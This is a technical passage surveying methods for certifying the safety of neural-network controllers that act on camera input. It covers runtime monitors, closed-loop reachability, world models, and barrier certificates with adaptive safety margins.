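Sinha and colleagues tested the method on a simulated aircraft taxiing along a runway. They trained its perception network on 40,000 images from clear mornings, then exposed it to rain, snow and darkness. They calibrated the monitor on 100 runs and tested it on 900. At a risk tolerance of 10%, the aircraft never left the runway. In over 80% of the runs where the monitor triggered the fallback, the aircraft would have failed without it. False alarms were close to zero even at a tolerance of 5%.

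This guarantee holds on average over runs, whereas a robustness certificate applies to a single input. The guarantee can cover weather that changes an image far beyond any certified radius, provided the test runs included such weather. But an attacker who alters images while keeping the anomaly score low would violate its assumptions. The controller also cannot return to normal operation after an alarm, so a false alarm ends the mission.

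### When one prediction affects the next

Yang and colleagues tested on collections of images, so a wrong prediction could not affect the next image. In a moving vehicle, each command changes the vehicle's position and therefore the next image. Robustness certificates concern one pass through a network. Fink, Adiego and colleagues, in *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN*, call such properties static and distinguish them from feedback-loop properties, which concern whole sequences of states.

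Suppose a vehicle corrects half of its measured distance from the centre line at every step, and each measurement can be off by up to 0.1 metres. One altered measurement moves a centred vehicle by at most 0.05 metres. If an attacker shifts every measurement by the full 0.1 metres in the same direction, the vehicle settles 0.1 metres off centre.

Closed-loop reachability analysis computes, for each step, a region that contains every state the system could reach. Bounding the controller's output first and then applying those bounds to the vehicle's motion gives very loose results. The table shows the largest possible distance from the centre line for a vehicle that starts at most 1 metre from it.

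| Step | Controller and motion analysed together | Analysed separately |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 m | 1 m |
| 1 | 0.55 m | 1.55 m |
| 2 | 0.33 m | 2.38 m |
| 3 | 0.21 m | 3.61 m |

The separate analysis has to allow for a vehicle on the far right steering further right, which this controller never does. *Neural Network Verification in Control* (Everett, 2021) compared both approaches on a simple system whose controller had two layers of five units. The computed region was about 650,000 times too large with a separate analysis and 1,590 times too large with a joint one. Splitting the starting region into 16 parts reduced the excess to a factor of 34, and the calculation still took only 0.26 seconds.

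*Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) assumes that the estimated state is always within a fixed distance of the true one. Its method works backward from failure to compute all the states from which some sequence of estimation errors within that distance leads to a failure. Any other starting state is safe. If the controller is a neural network, formal verification tools first bound the commands it could give at each state. These certified output bounds can then be used in a proof about the whole system, but the proof still needs a valid limit on the perception error.

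For a controller that acts directly on images, the analysis also needs a model of the image the camera would produce from each position. In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) trained a small network to generate these images from the vehicle's state and a few physical quantities, such as lighting. They divided the possible starting states of an emergency-braking system into cells. For each cell, they searched for an unsafe run and, if they found none, tried to prove that all runs from that cell are safe.

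On a version of the task with an older image generator, their procedure settled every cell, while the best earlier verifier had left 38% of the state space undecided. On the colour version, which had no earlier reported results, it settled over 80% with their own image model. A settled cell may be safe or unsafe, so these figures do not give the share of safe states. The proofs apply to the real system only as far as the generated images match the real camera's.

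### Lyapunov and barrier certificates

Control engineers also use the word "certificate" for a function that proves a property of the whole controlled system.

| Certificate | Subject | What it proves |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | one prediction | the class is constant within a radius |
| Lyapunov | a controlled system | the system settles at its target |
| Barrier | a controlled system | the system never enters an unsafe state |

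A Lyapunov function is zero at the target, positive elsewhere, and decreases as the system moves. For the vehicle above, the squared distance from the centre line is a Lyapunov function, because without measurement error it shrinks to a quarter of its value at every step. With errors of up to 0.1 metres, the squared distance is guaranteed to decrease only while the vehicle is more than 0.1 metres off centre.

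A barrier function B must meet three conditions. It is at least zero at every starting state and negative at every unsafe state. Where it is positive or zero, it may fall only at a limited rate, which reaches zero when B does. The system can then never cross from positive to negative values. For a car that can brake at 5 m/s², one choice is

B = distance to the obstacle − speed² / 10.

At 50 metres and 20 m/s, B is 10, so the car could still stop with 10 metres to spare. If the obstacle is really 35 metres away, B is −5 and a collision is unavoidable. A barrier certificate therefore still depends on reliable perception. If the distance can be wrong by up to 3 metres, the controller has to keep the measured B at 3 or more. Lin and colleagues describe measurement-robust barrier functions, which include such an allowance, but note that a suitable function may not exist if the error is large.

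For complex systems, B is often a neural network, and proving its conditions for every state can take too long. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) describes a monitor that checks them while the system is running. At regular intervals, the monitor observes the current state, computes a region that contains every state the system could soon reach, and verifies the conditions only there. A failed check can trigger a fallback.

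The system keeps moving during each check, so the monitor has to look ahead. Henzinger and colleagues prove that it warns in time if each check finishes within one observation interval and covers the time the fallback needs plus two intervals. If a vehicle needs 3 seconds to stop and the monitor observes it every 0.1 seconds, each check must cover 3.2 seconds and finish within 0.1 seconds. The proof assumes that the monitor observes the true state, so an altered camera image could cause errors in the monitor as well as the controller.

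### Safety margins certified during operation

A barrier certificate also relies on a model of how the system moves. If the model is slightly wrong, the controller needs a safety margin, and a margin that covers the worst imaginable error makes the system slow. *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann, October 2026) presents a way to reduce the margin with data collected during operation.

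Their controller accepts a command only if the predicted next value of the barrier function, minus a margin c, is at least a fixed share of the current value. With a current value of 10, a share of 80% and a margin of 1, the prediction must be at least 9. If the actual value is no more than 1 below the prediction, it is at least 8, the required 80% of the current value.

The controller starts with a large margin that is known to be safe and tests smaller ones. Each smaller margin has an evidence score that starts at 1. In one of the paper's examples, the score rises by 5% after each step when the model's error stays within that margin and falls by 45% after each step when it doesn't. The method certifies the margin when the score reaches 20, which takes at least 62 steps. If the true risk of exceeding the margin were 10% or more at every step, the probability of the score ever reaching 20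 would be at most 5%. This holds however often the controller checks the score, which is why the method is called anytime-valid.

The certificate shows only that the risk was low at some point during the test. To use the margin later, the controller needs a known bound on how much the risk can have risen since then, given changes in the system's state, its commands and the disturbances. If this bound holds and the initial margin is safe, the probability is at least 1 − δ that the risk of violating the barrier condition does not exceed a chosen limit α₀ at any step.

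Trakas and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot in a maze, with α₀ = 30%. In 200 runs with δ = 20%, the best variant reduced the average margin by 48% and the mission time from 54.4 to 51.3 seconds. The estimated risk never exceeded the limit, but the robot violated the barrier condition in 7.4% of steps, compared with none under the original margin.

A violation does not necessarily make the robot unsafe, because the barrier function can fall too fast and still remain positive. But a limit of 30% per step guarantees little over a longer period. With these settings, the paper's upper bound on the probability of leaving the safe region reaches 100% five steps after the earliest possible certificate. A guarantee that is useful for a long mission would need a far smaller α₀, and certifying a margin at a lower risk requires more data. The method also assumes that the controller knows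 the robot's exact state, so the margin covers errors in the motion model but not altered images.
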